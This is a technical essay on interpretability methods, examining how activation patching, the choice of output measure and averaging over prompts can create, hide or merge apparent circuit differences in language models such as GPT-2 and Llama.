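In a network, unlike in a trial, researchers can test exclusion by measuring the direct effect in each class. They run the model on the corrupted prompt with the component frozen at its clean activation (a denoising run). They then subtract this run's output from the clean output to get the direct effect for that prompt pair, and compare the class averages. To test the version of exclusion that puts INT in the indirect effect, they instead subtract the corrupted output from the output of a noising run. If the average direct effects are equal across classes in one version but not in the other, the average interaction differs between the classes.

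This test is more complete than Guo and colleagues' partial test because it switches everything outside the component together, so it captures every route around the component, including unidentified ones. It cannot show which of those routes differs between the classes.

If the two groups in the example with total effects of 3 and 5 were classes of prompts, and the mediator were a component, the test would also determine the mediator's effect on the output. Denoising the component would raise the output by 2 in the first class and 4 in the second if each unit of the mediator adds 2, by 1 and 2 if each unit adds 1, and by nothing in either class if the component has no effect.

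But once researchers have these numbers, they can decide whether the component is active without assuming exclusion or comparing total effects between classes. The denoising run that gives the direct effect also gives the indirect effect, which is the total effect minus the direct effect. By Fu and Slough's definition, the component is active if the indirect effect is nonzero for at least one pair and inactive if it is zero for every pair, whether or not the classes differ.

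The comparison can still show how much of a behavioural difference runs through a component. In the example, the total effects differ by 2, and the component accounts for all of this difference in the top row of the table, half in the middle row and none in the bottom row. Patching one class alone would not provide these shares. They depend on whether INT counts as part of the indirect or direct effect, so researchers should report both versions when the interaction is large.

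Comparing total effects is also a way to decide where to patch. Because the comparison takes little compute, a researcher can run it on many possible classes and then patch components only in those where the behaviour differs. This search will miss cases like the OR gate, where the total effect is the same in both classes but the network produces it differently.

Researchers need the full argument from class differences only when they cannot use patching, for instance when a company lets outsiders see a model's outputs but not its activations. As in a trial, they must then defend exclusion from background knowledge, in this case what they know about the prompts. They can at least report how large a violation would overturn the conclusion. For example, if the total effects are 3 and 5, a direct effect that is 2 larger in the second class would explain the whole difference without any contribution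 from the component.

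## Output measures that create or hide differences between input classes

A patching effect is a change in some output measure, which so far has usually been the logit difference. Researchers also report probabilities, accuracy and scores divided by the total effect. All of these are computed from the same logits, but a component can have equal effects in two input classes on one measure and very unequal effects on another.

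### Directly and indirectly affected outcomes

If exclusion holds, Fu and Slough's Proposition 1 lets a researcher infer from a group difference that a mechanism is active, but only for outcomes that the mechanism affects directly. They call an outcome indirectly affected if it is a non-linear function of another outcome that causally precedes it. All other outcomes count as directly affected, including linear rescalings such as a change of units.

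In one example, voters learn about the incumbent after a natural disaster. Learning directly changes how much a voter values the incumbent, and it can indirectly change his vote because he picks the candidate he values more. A voter's general bias towards the incumbent doesn't change how much he learns, but it determines how close he is to switching candidates. The disaster's effect on votes can therefore differ between biased and unbiased voters, as if bias were part of the mechanism.

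Fu and Slough show this with a numerical example about turnout. A mobilisation campaign Z is 1 for citizens it reaches and 0 for the others. X1 follows a standard normal distribution, X2 is 0 or 1, and a citizen's utility from voting is

U = (1 + Z)·X1 + X2.

Citizens vote if U is at least 0. The campaign changes U by X1, whatever the value of X2, so X2 moderates nothing. Exclusion holds because there is only one mechanism. The average effect on U is 0 in both groups, but the effects on turnout differ:

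1. With X2 = 0, citizens vote if X1 ≥ 0 without the campaign and if 2·X1 ≥ 0 with it. These conditions are the same, so the effect is 0.
2. With X2 = 1 and no campaign, citizens vote if X1 ≥ −1, which has a probability of about 0.84.
3. With X2 = 1 and the campaign, they vote if 2·X1 + 1 ≥ 0, or X1 ≥ −1/2, which has a probability of about 0.69.
4. The effect with X2 = 1 is therefore about −0.15.

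The citizens who stop voting have an X1 between −1 and −1/2. The campaign doubles their reluctance, so the extra 1 from X2 no longer outweighs it. A researcher who saw only turnout would find effects of −0.15 and 0 and might conclude that X2 moderates a mechanism.

Proposition 3 covers the general case in which exclusion holds but the observed outcome is indirectly affected. A difference between groups then implies only that the moderator is relevant, meaning that it has some effect on the underlying outcome. The mechanism of interest may be active or inactive. Proposition 4 covers the absence of a difference, which implies only that the moderator is one of the possible covariates, as the researcher already knew. Fu and Slough state this uninformative result deliberately.

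One simulation of treatment effects on attitudes to greenhouse gas regulation used data from a 2020 American election survey. For some effect sizes, a partisan difference on a yes/no measure was easier to detect when the treatment moved all partisans' underlying attitudes equally than when it moved them by different amounts.

Social scientists can try to reconstruct utility from people's choices, but this requires strong assumptions about how utility leads to choice. A researcher with access to a network's logits can read a quantity much closer to the mechanism.

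### The same push from two baselines

In a network, the logit difference d is roughly analogous to utility, because it is close to a linear function of the final residual stream. Probability and accuracy are non-linear functions of d. If the two names are the only possible answers, the probability of the correct name is 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

Suppose that restoring a component adds 2 to the logit difference in both classes, from a corrupted baseline of −1 in class 1 and 3 in class 2. The table also includes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The KL rows assume that the patch restores the clean output exactly and so removes the whole divergence between the clean and corrupted outputs.

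| Effect of the patch on | Class 1 (−1 to 1) | Class 2 (3 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 2 | 2 |
| Probability of the correct name | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Log probability of the correct name | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| KL divergence from the clean output | −0.46 | −0.03 |
| Accuracy | From wrong to right | No change |

Only the logit difference is the same in both classes. On every other measure, the component looks much more important in class 1, but only because the baselines differ. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

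Probability and accuracy, two of the most common measures, can also hide a real difference in the component's effect on the logits. If the component added only 0.2 in class 1 but still added 2 in class 2, a tenfold difference, the probability would rise by about 0.04 in both classes and accuracy would not change in either.

The same non-linearity makes a component and its bypass interact in their effect on probability even when they don't interact in the logits. Suppose the corrupted logit difference is −1 and the clean one is 5, with the component contributing 2 and the bypass 4. Noising and denoising both change the logit difference by 2, so INT is zero. But denoising raises the probability by 0.46, while noising lowers it by only 0.04. Exclusion also depends on the measure, because a bypass that adds the same amount to the logits in two classes can have different direct effects on their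 probabilities.

*Beyond Patching* (2026), a paper on circuit discovery, argues instead that the difference between the two answers' probabilities is more comparable across prompts than the unnormalised logit difference, because it always lies between −1 and 1. Even so, the baseline still affects this measure, which changes by 0.92 in class 1 and 0.08 in class 2 in the worked case. Probabilities are more useful when many answers are correct. In the Greater-Than task, a researcher can add up the probabilities of all valid years and subtract those of all invalid ones, whereas a difference between two logits would depend on which years were chosen. *Beyond Patching* reports both measures.

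### Normalised faithfulness

Dividing by the total effect gives every class a scale on which 1 means full recovery. If a circuit leaves part of the total effect unrecovered, its normalised faithfulness is

1 − (unrecovered gap ÷ total effect).

If a circuit leaves a logit difference gap of 0.5 unrecovered in two input classes, it scores 0.5 in a class where the total effect is 1 and 0.9 in a class where it is 5. It seems to fail in the first class and succeed in the second, even though the gap is the same. Equal scores can be just as misleading, because a score of 0.9 in both classes corresponds to a gap of 0.1 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

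The order of averaging and dividing also affects the result. For one prompt from each of these classes, averaging the two scores gives 0.7, while dividing the total amount recovered (5) by the total to be recovered (6) gives 0.83. Dividing the sums gives more weight to prompts with large total effects. Averaging the scores weights prompts equally, but a prompt whose total effect is close to zero can dominate the result.

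Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured the IOI circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the full model's and found that the percentage was systematically higher for BABA prompts than for ABBA prompts. This might mean that the circuit leaves out more of what the model does on ABBA prompts, but a smaller logit difference in the full model on BABA prompts could produce the same pattern.

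Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's average. Averaging the percentages for individual prompts instead gave a substantially higher score, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. For example, a circuit scores 15,000% if it produces a logit difference of 1.5 on a prompt where the full model's is 0.01. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

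The score also depended on the method for replacing activations outside the circuit. Replacing individual connections gave much higher scores than replacing whole heads, and averaging over more three-name prompts raised the score. Researchers comparing input classes therefore have to use the same replacement method for each.

Normalisation remains common. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), a study of a transformer that predicts the rank of elliptic curves, uses the normalised logit difference averaged over 200 pairs. This is reasonable for comparing positions within one set of pairs, because every position shares the same denominators, but the denominators usually differ between two input classes.

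### How the measure and the corruption change localisation

In 2023, Zhang and Nanda tested how much the choice of measure matters in practice. They gave GPT-2 XL factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and restored MLP outputs five layers at a time. They then divided the summed effects at the last token of the subject by those at its middle tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio measured by probability | Ratio measured by logit difference |
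|---|---|---|
| Another subject replaces the original | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise added to the subject's embeddings | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token matters most under both corruptions when the researchers measure probability. When they measure logit difference, it matters only slightly more than any other token if they replace the subject with another, and it no longer matters most if they add noise.

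On the IOI task, the probability measure missed head 11.10, a negative name mover, when Zhang and Nanda replaced the repeated subject with the indirect object. The correct name's average probability in the corrupted run was 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. The detection threshold was a drop of 0.027, and head 11.10 lowered the probability by 0.022. When the corrupted prompt contained three unrelated names instead, the average probability was 0.0005 and the measure missed both negative name movers. The logit difference has no such floor, and it detected both heads under both corruptions.

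Because probability cannot fall below zero, measuring effects in probability could easily create a false difference between classes. If the corrupted probability is 0.13 in one class and 0.0005 in another, a negative head can show a clear effect in the first class and almost none in the second, even though it subtracts the same amount from the logits in both.

The corruption method affects results even when the output measure stays the same. In the factual task, adding noise produced a peak in the early and middle MLP layers two to five times as high as replacing the subject did. Noise may do more than remove information. On clean IOI prompts, the name movers put 0.58 of their attention on the indirect object. With noise, they put 0.26 on the indirect object and 0.21 on the subject. Restoring the S-inhibition heads then recovered only 49% of the logit difference, compared with 104% when Zhang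 and Nanda replaced the name instead. If noise disrupts one class of prompts more than another, the same heads will seem to matter less in that class.

The results also depend on which tokens the researchers corrupt. Almost every method found all three name movers when they corrupted the first two names instead of the repeated subject.

Later studies report closer agreement between measures. *Weight Patching* (2026) found that KL divergence and a measure based on an internal vector gave nearly identical maps of important components in Llama-3.1-8B on one task. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), which studies vectors that make a model refuse requests, found that logit difference and a version of KL divergence gave only marginally different results.

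In the two-name case, probability and logit difference rank components in the same order on any single prompt, because all components start from the same baseline. Baselines differ between prompts, so the two measures can agree about which components matter within each class and still disagree about how much a component's effect changes between classes.

### What each measure leaves out

The logit difference compares only the chosen answers, so it hides changes to every other token. A patch can raise the difference by making the correct answer more likely or by making the wrong one less likely. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch can also raise it by damaging the model, because a corrupted model often strongly favours the wrong answer and the damage can push the output towards uniform. If the corrupted logit difference is −3 in one class and −1 in another, a patch that makes the output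 uniform would add 3 in the first class and 1 in the second. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the individual logits or log probabilities.

KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, so it detects changes that the logit difference misses, including some unrelated to the task. *What Drives Representation Steering?* points out that measuring only the distance from the corrupted output can give a high score to a connection that also moves the output away from the clean output. The paper's directional version of the measure subtracts the distance from the clean output, so moving towards that output raises the score.

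Accuracy matches what users of a model usually care about. But if several components contribute to an answer, an analysis based on accuracy may attribute the whole effect to the one that moves the answer across the threshold.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares circuits found on different kinds of input. It measures faithfulness by KL divergence and also reports the circuit's accuracy and the correct token's average probability. All three depend on how confident the model is on each kind of input, so differences in the scores may partly reflect differences in confidence.

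Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several measures and trusting the logit difference most when the measures disagree. They reason that components add vectors to the residual stream, so a component can easily add a fixed amount to the logit difference but can't easily do the same to a probability.

### Why the logit difference is only approximately additive

The final normalisation, which also contributes to self-repair, divides the residual stream by its standard deviation σ. Suppose a component writes the same vector in two input classes, but σ is 1 in the first class and 1.25 in the second. If the vector adds 2 to the logit difference in the first class, it adds 1.6 in the second, ignoring the component's own effect on σ. Anything else at that position can change σ, including information unrelated to the names.

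*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) measured the error that arises when researchers estimate a head's direct effect by holding LayerNorm's standard deviation, σ, at its recorded value, as they often do. In GPT-2 small, these estimates differed from the true direct effects on the correct token's logit by 49% of the true effects' average size (confidence interval 30% to 66%). Baroni and colleagues then replaced each σ with a constant, one normalisation layer at a time, and fine-tuned the model to compensate, which reduced the error to zero.

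*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) reports better results for a similar shortcut. The shortcut's estimates showed the same pattern as patched direct effects and differed only in magnitude. This is enough to find the important neurons, but it may not be enough to compare classes, because that comparison depends on magnitudes.

So-called confidence neurons in the last MLP work mainly through σ, the divisor in the final normalisation. They have large weights and a nearly uniform direct effect on all logits. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three such neurons with their averages, GPT-2 medium's predictions got worse, but the same replacement had no effect in the model without normalisation. Suppose a neuron of this kind lowers σ enough to raise every logit difference by 20%. It adds 0.2 in a class where the logit difference is 1, and 1 in a class where it is 5.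 The absolute change differs between the classes only because their logit differences did to begin with, so relative change is the better measure for this neuron, though no single scale is right for every component.

Networks have other non-linear steps besides normalisation. Attribution patching estimates patching effects from gradients, as if the output responded linearly. Baroni and colleagues tested it on 480 IOI prompts and found that it was no more accurate in the model without normalisation, which suggests that other non-linear steps limit its accuracy. An early-layer head affects the logits through those steps, so even the logit difference is what Fu and Slough would call an indirectly affected outcome for that head.

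A researcher can take the measurement closer to the component. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using internal quantities, such as a name mover head's attention to the indirect object, which the S-inhibition heads affect more directly than the logits. However, attention weights are non-linear functions of attention scores, so the scores are safer for comparing classes.

### When a difference appears on only one measure

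If a component's effects differ between classes in probability or accuracy but not in logit difference, the model's behaviour does depend more on the component in one class, but this is not evidence that the component does something different there. To test whether different baselines explain the difference, the researcher can add each prompt's measured logit effect to one shared baseline and recompute the probabilities. In the worked case, adding an effect of 2 to a baseline of −1 raises the probability by 0.46 in both classes, so the baselines explain the whole difference. If a difference remains in a two-answer task, the logit effects have the same average in both classes but different distributions.

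An intervention's effect on logit difference can differ between input classes when its effect on probability or accuracy does not. Such a difference can be real but have little effect on behaviour, for instance because the model is already nearly certain in one class. Before attributing the difference to the component, the researcher should check whether σ differs between the classes and whether the correct or the incorrect logit moved. The interaction with the bypass is another possible explanation.

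*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) studies how a number in the prompt, the anchor, pulls a model's answer towards it. It measures this bias by shifts in the probabilities of candidate values, but searches for the responsible components using the logit difference between the correct answer and the anchor. One class of questions could therefore show a larger bias than another even if every component had the same effect on the logits in both.

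When input classes differ only in KL divergence, the component may be changing the probabilities of other tokens in one class, or the classes may start from different levels of confidence. Checking which tokens' probabilities changed can distinguish these explanations. Some disagreements between measures are too large for either explanation. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a study of how models adapt to a partner's expertise, reports that patching left only about 67% of the five most likely next tokens unchanged at layer 32, while KL divergences were around 0.00000001. A divergence that small allows only tiny changes in probability, so the top five could change that much only if many tokens were almost tied. Alternatively, one of the measures may contain an error.

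If only the normalised scores differ, the classes have different total effects, and the component or circuit may contribute the same amount in both. If only the raw effects differ, the contribution grows in proportion to the total effect. For example, a component that contributes 0.5 of a total effect of 1 in one class and 2.5 of a total effect of 5 in a second class contributes half of the effect in each. The component may scale the logits, as a confidence neuron does, or all the components may receive a stronger signal in the second class.

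## Averaging over inputs that the model handles in different ways

A reported patching effect is usually an average over many prompts, whatever the output measure. If the model handles some of those prompts differently, the average can hide a component that matters on only a few of them. A circuit built from such averages can also combine components that never work together on any prompt.

### Effects on a prompt, in a class and over a dataset

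Noising a component on one prompt pair gives an exact effect, but only for that pair. The average effect over a class, such as all ABBA prompts, shows how much the component matters for the class in general, but does not show that any single prompt has an effect of that size. *Causal quartets* (2023), a statistics paper, plots four patterns that all have an average effect of 0.1: a constant effect, effects that vary a little, effects that vary a lot, and occasional large effects.

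The average over a dataset weights each class by its share of the prompts:

dataset average = Σ (share of class k) × (average effect in class k).

If noising a head lowers the logit difference by 2 on ABBA prompts and by 0 on BABA prompts, the average reduction across the dataset is 1 when half the prompts are ABBA and 0.2 when a tenth are. Whoever builds the dataset chooses these shares. The average therefore supports a claim about performance on that mixture of prompts, but not the claim that every kind of prompt in it depends on the head.

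The class average corresponds to the conditional average treatment effect (CATE), which *Causal Inference* (2025) lists alongside the individual and average effects. Mechanistic Validity's *A03 — Rubin Potential Outcomes / CATE*, an online guide to testing circuits, applies the CATE to components, with normal operation as the treatment and ablation as the control. In its invented example, a head with an average effect of 0.3 has an effect of 0.9 on syntactically complex inputs and 0 on simple ones. These two effects would average to 0.3 if a third of the inputs were complex.

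If a component's effects vary within classes, equal averages across all classes do not imply that it is always active, although the guide interprets them that way. For example, a component with an effect of 2 on half the prompts in every class and 0 on the other half has an average effect of 1 in every class.

### Cancellation and dilution

Suppose a researcher noises four components on 100 prompts and keeps those with an average effect of at least 0.3:

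| Component | Effects on the 100 prompts | Average effect | Average absolute effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 on all 100 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | +1 on 50 and −1 on 50 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 2 on 10 and 0 on 90 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| D | +0.4 on 50 and −0.4 on 50, depending on which names appear | 0 | 0.4 |

Only A passes. B changes the output more than A does on every prompt, but its positive and negative effects cancel. C has the largest effect on ten prompts, but including the other ninety makes its average too low to pass. C would pass if its prompts made up at least 15% of the dataset, because 0.15 × 2 = 0.3.

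Averaging absolute effects would recover B, but it would also admit D, whose effects depend only on incidental details. It would not help with C, and it would hide whether a component helps or harms the behaviour.

Both problems also arise within a single prompt, because automatic methods often sum a connection's scores over all token positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) shows that a connection with scores of opposite sign at different positions can drop to the bottom of the ranking. A connection with a high score at one position can also rank below connections with lower scores at many positions.

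*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* scored each connection separately at each position in five models. When two circuits shared a connection, its scores were distributed slightly more similarly across positions if both circuits came from the same kind of input. Summing the scores over positions hides this small difference.

### Averaging edge scores before selecting edges

Most automatic circuit discovery works with edges, the connections between components. Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, give the usual score. With the sign reversed so that a helpful edge has a positive score, it is

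score of edge e = average over all prompts q of [L(q) − L(q with e corrupted)],

where L is an output measure such as the logit difference. Measuring this directly takes a separate run for every edge, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) estimates all the scores together. It multiplies the change in each edge's activation by the gradient of the output measure, averaged over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs.

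The researcher then keeps either a fixed number of the highest-scoring edges or every edge that scores above a threshold. Because the scores have already been averaged over prompts, they no longer show which prompts each edge mattered on. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, point out that this procedure assumes one mechanism per task. It always returns one circuit, and no step checks whether the model processes all the prompts in the same way.

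Averaging scores over prompts can merge two mechanisms into one circuit or leave one of them out. Suppose half the prompts use one mechanism and half use another. An edge that scores 2 on one half and 0 on the other has an average score of 1, the same as an edge that scores 1 on every prompt. Edges that neither mechanism uses average close to 0, so if the circuit can include enough edges, the search keeps those of both mechanisms and returns them as a single circuit. If only a few prompts use one of the mechanisms, its edges rank too low to be kept, as with component C above.

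### One circuit from two tasks

Rai and colleagues tested this by mixing tasks on purpose. In one experiment, half of the 600 prompts were additions such as "10 + 50 =". The other half tested entity binding, in which the model has to recall which object is in which box, as in "The cup is in box A, the hat is in box B. Box A contains the". They ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, kept the top 5% of edges, and measured normalised faithfulness on 200 new prompts from each task:

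| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, and the arithmetic circuit does worse on entity binding than a model with every edge corrupted. Yet the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. Of its edges, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. The mixed circuit is mostly parts of the two single-task circuits combined, but someone who saw only its high scores could easily take it for one mechanism that serves both tasks.

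A 5% circuit can also contain many edges that aren't needed to reach its score. All three circuits are the same size, so the mixed one includes only 43% of the arithmetic circuit's edges, yet it matches that circuit's score.

The result held across ten combinations of model and task pair. Every half-and-half circuit scored at least 0.46 on both of its tasks, while single-task circuits scored below 0.30 on the other task in 13 of 20 cases. But some pairs of tasks were less distinct than arithmetic and entity binding. In Llama, the circuit for sequence completion, where the model continues a repeated list of tokens, scored 0.55 on arithmetic.

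A circuit found on a mixed dataset can score well on a task that supplies less than half of the prompts. In GPT-2 small, a circuit found on sequence completion alone scored −0.47 on indirect object identification (IOI). When IOI prompts made up 30% of the dataset, the mixed circuit reached 88% of the score of a circuit found on IOI alone, and at 40% it matched that circuit.

Merging does not always occur. With edge attribution patching (EAP), a cruder gradient method, the half-and-half circuit for arithmetic and entity binding scored 0.71 on arithmetic but 0.08 on entity binding, even though 73% of its edges came from the entity-binding circuit. The share of edges from a circuit therefore does not show whether its mechanism still works, since 43% was enough for arithmetic under EAP-IG but 73% was not enough for entity binding under EAP.

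### Variants of one task

A model could use several mechanisms even on a dataset for a single task, so Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity, the syntax or the kind of words. For IOI, they used ABBA and BABA prompts, prompts with three people, passive sentences, and prompts with "Person X" and "Person Y" in place of names.

They ran transfer tests on pairs of variants that differed in one respect. A transfer failed if the circuit from the other variant scored lower than the target variant's own circuit by more than resampling the test prompts would explain. The table counts the pairs across three models:

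| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mainly reflect that task. For sequence completion, one circuit handled all the variants tested.

A one-way transfer is hard to interpret. Rai and colleagues suggest that one variant's mechanism may include the other's, or that the two mechanisms may be distinct but share some parts. The first explanation would fit Llama's results on IOI prompts with two and three people. The three-person circuit scores 0.98 on two-person prompts, where the two-person circuit scores 0.90. The two-person circuit scores only 0.57 on three-person prompts, where the three-person circuit scores 0.98.

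Their detailed results suggest a third explanation, that one of the circuits is simply poor. ABBA and BABA prompts in GPT-2 small are one of the one-way pairs:

| Circuit | Faithfulness on ABBA | Faithfulness on BABA |
|---|---|---|
| Found on ABBA | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Found on BABA | 0.55 | 0.85 |

The ABBA circuit fails to transfer to BABA prompts because it scores 0.52 on them, far below the BABA circuit's 0.85. But the ABBA circuit does almost as well on BABA prompts as on its own, so the failure is weak evidence of a mechanism specific to ABBA. Comparing each circuit with itself across the two classes would reverse the asymmetry, because the BABA circuit loses 0.30 and the ABBA circuit only 0.07. Rai and colleagues have a good reason to compare circuits on the same prompts, since normalised scores from different classes have different denominators, but a fair reading still needs all four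 scores.

The seven pairs that fail both ways are better evidence of different mechanisms. The most convincing three are the IOI prompts with names and with letters, which fail both ways in all three models. Another pair, in Llama, is three-person prompts and prompts with an added sentence. The last three are pairs of entity-binding variants that ask about different positions in a list of eight.

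Some of these failures are marginal. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for the eighth position scores 0.96 on questions about the third position, while the third position's own circuit scores 1.08. The test counts this as a failure because 0.96 is lower, even though a score of 1 means a perfect match with the full model and 0.96 is closer to 1.

The circuits' edges are less informative than the scores. Rai and colleagues measured overlap as the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The median was 0.54 for pairs that transfer both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs that transfer neither way. Even two circuits from separate halves of the same variant's prompts overlapped by only 0.58.

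### The IOI circuit on changed prompts

The test itself can also make a circuit fail on a new class of prompts. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the 2022 IOI circuit on prompts where its published explanation implies it should fail. Their DoubleIO prompts repeat the indirect object once in an added sentence, as Wang and colleagues had done, and their TripleIO prompts repeat it twice. If the circuit works by suppressing the repeated name, it should no longer be able to distinguish the name to suppress.

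| Prompts | Logit difference, 2022 circuit | Logit difference, full model | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.12 | 3.48 | 0.90 |
| DoubleIO | 2.72 | 2.12 | 1.29 |
| TripleIO | 3.17 | 1.23 | 2.59 |

The full model performs worse on the new prompts, but the isolated circuit performs almost as well as before. Nainani and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the knockout that isolates the circuit. The 2022 circuit lets information reach the duplicate-token heads only from the second "John", because no other name was repeated in the original prompts. The knockout therefore removes the signal that "Mary" is repeated too. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "Mary" and the second "John". In the isolated circuit it attends mainly to "John", so the circuit reliably suppresses the wrong answer. They call this S2 Hacking,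 and it is an artifact of the knockout, since the full model doesn't solve the prompts this way.

They then built circuits for the DoubleIO and TripleIO prompts, using the same 26 heads as the original circuit. The DoubleIO circuit adds 10 edges to the original 110 and the TripleIO circuit adds 20, so 92% and 85% of their edges come from the original. Their scores are 0.765 and 0.778. Building them by adding edges to the original circuit makes a finding of reuse more likely, but path patching on the new prompts also identified the same name movers and S-inhibition heads.

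The three kinds of prompt thus share a circuit if a circuit is a list of heads, but not if it is a list of edges. Within the DoubleIO prompts, too, the model and its circuit both did better when the indirect object came first, and the overall logit difference looked like an average of the values for the two orders. Head 2.2 attended mainly to whichever name appeared first, and this may help determine which of the repeated names the model suppresses.

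### Circuits for single prompts

If averaging can merge mechanisms, a researcher might instead find a circuit for each prompt and check whether the circuits fall into groups. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) does this with ACC++, a method that needs one ordinary run of the model and no patching.

It exploits how a head decides where to attend. Before normalisation, the attention from a destination token d to a source token s is

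score = x_dᵀ Ω x_s,

where x_d and x_s are the residual streams at the two tokens and Ω is a matrix fixed by the head's weights. A singular value decomposition splits Ω into pairs of directions, and the head can respond to a separate signal along each pair. The tracing then works backwards from the answer:

1. Start with a head that directly affects the correct answer's logit, and a pair of tokens that it connects.
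2. Write the residual stream at the destination token as the sum of the outputs of all earlier components.
3. Project each output onto each of the head's directions. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
4. Rank the candidates by their estimated contribution to the attention weight, and subtract them in that order until the weight falls below a threshold. The subtracted candidates are the signals that caused the attention.
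5. Do the same for the source token, then repeat the process for the earlier heads that produced the signals.

The subtraction uses recorded values and requires no corrupted prompt, so the result cannot depend on the choice of one. But the method explains why heads attend where they do, not how much each component changes the output. It also doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write a signal.

Franco and colleagues traced circuits for IOI prompts in both name orders (ABBA and BABA) and 15 wordings, using only prompts that the model answered correctly. They grouped the circuits by the number of signals shared. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clearly separated groups, one for each name order, and wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed many smaller groups that followed the wording. Prompts for the same task can therefore group differently in different models.

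Many of the signals in GPT-2 small were the same for both name orders. Name mover 9.9 appears in both groups, but the signals it receives at the end of the prompt differ between the two orders and have a negative cosine similarity. Franco and colleagues used a language model to label the signals, and they describe the BABA signal as marking the second item in a pair. Four heads write this signal at the indirect object's position. In ABBA prompts the indirect object comes first, and the signals look more like general cues about sentence structure. The researchers treat these labels as suggestive, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed their interpretability test.

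They conclude that the two orders use different upstream mechanisms, but some of the difference would arise even from a single mechanism. Swapping the S-inhibition heads' outputs between ABBA and BABA prompts had already shown that these heads pass on information about name order. A single mechanism that directs the name movers' attention to the first or second name has to send different signals for the two orders. The different sources of the signals are therefore better evidence for two mechanisms than the negative similarity at head 9.9.

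Franco and colleagues found a similar pattern across languages. The multilingual model mGPT used many of the same components on IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The circuits grouped first by sentence template and then by language, because some signals were specific to one language. Averaging the scores of whole heads would find the shared components but miss these differences.

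### The case for averaging

The average can still be useful despite these results, because a shared circuit may be the right level of description. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found a separate circuit, consisting of the top 10% of components, for each of 1,000 prompts on six tasks in five models. They then measured the share of each circuit made up of components that appeared in the circuits for at least half of the task's prompts. The median share was 88.6% for attention heads and MLP blocks, but 3.9% for individual MLP neurons.

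Researchers can therefore average over prompts with some confidence to find which heads and MLP blocks a model uses for a task. The same approach applied to neurons would capture only a small part of what happens on a typical prompt. Even so, removing the shared neurons damaged performance on most tasks much more than removing random neurons did.

High agreement between prompts at the level of heads and MLP blocks doesn't show that the model solves them by one task-specific mechanism, though. Most of the shared components were MLP blocks that the model seems to need for almost any task. Removing one task's circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did.

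The other argument for averaging is that the effect on a single IOI prompt depends on incidental choices of names, object and corrupted prompt, as well as on the mechanism. The denoising effect of name mover 10.0 has a standard deviation larger than its mean, so a single prompt is weak evidence of the head's usual role. Averaging over 100 prompts reduces the standard error to about an eighth of the mean.

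Selecting edges from single prompts has the same problem. Wu and Barez chose 1,000 edges in GPT-2 small for each IOI prompt separately, and these circuits recovered less than half of the model's performance on average. A circuit of the same size built from scores averaged over the dataset recovered about 65% of the model's overall performance. They suggest that an edge carrying irrelevant information can score highly on one prompt by chance, and that averaging lowers the scores of such edges. Two prompts can therefore yield different circuits even if the model handles them in the same way, and circuits with few edges in common can also perform the same function.

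To find better circuits for single prompts, they scored the edges on each prompt and on several rewordings of it. They then built a circuit from each set of scores and kept the one that best matched the model on the original prompt. For one IOI prompt, 66 edges appeared in all of these 500-edge circuits and in the circuit for the whole dataset, which is preliminary evidence of a common core. Another 23 edges were missing only from the circuit built on the original wording, so the search probably overlooked them.

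Averaging the scores over a prompt and its rewordings worked no better than using the prompt alone. Wu and Barez think averaging may lower the rank of edges that are crucial only to the original prompt. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, instead resample the prompts repeatedly and look for edges whose scores stay consistent. This filter removes edges whose scores depend on a few odd prompts. It would also tend to remove component B from the earlier example, because its average would be slightly positive in some samples and slightly negative in others.

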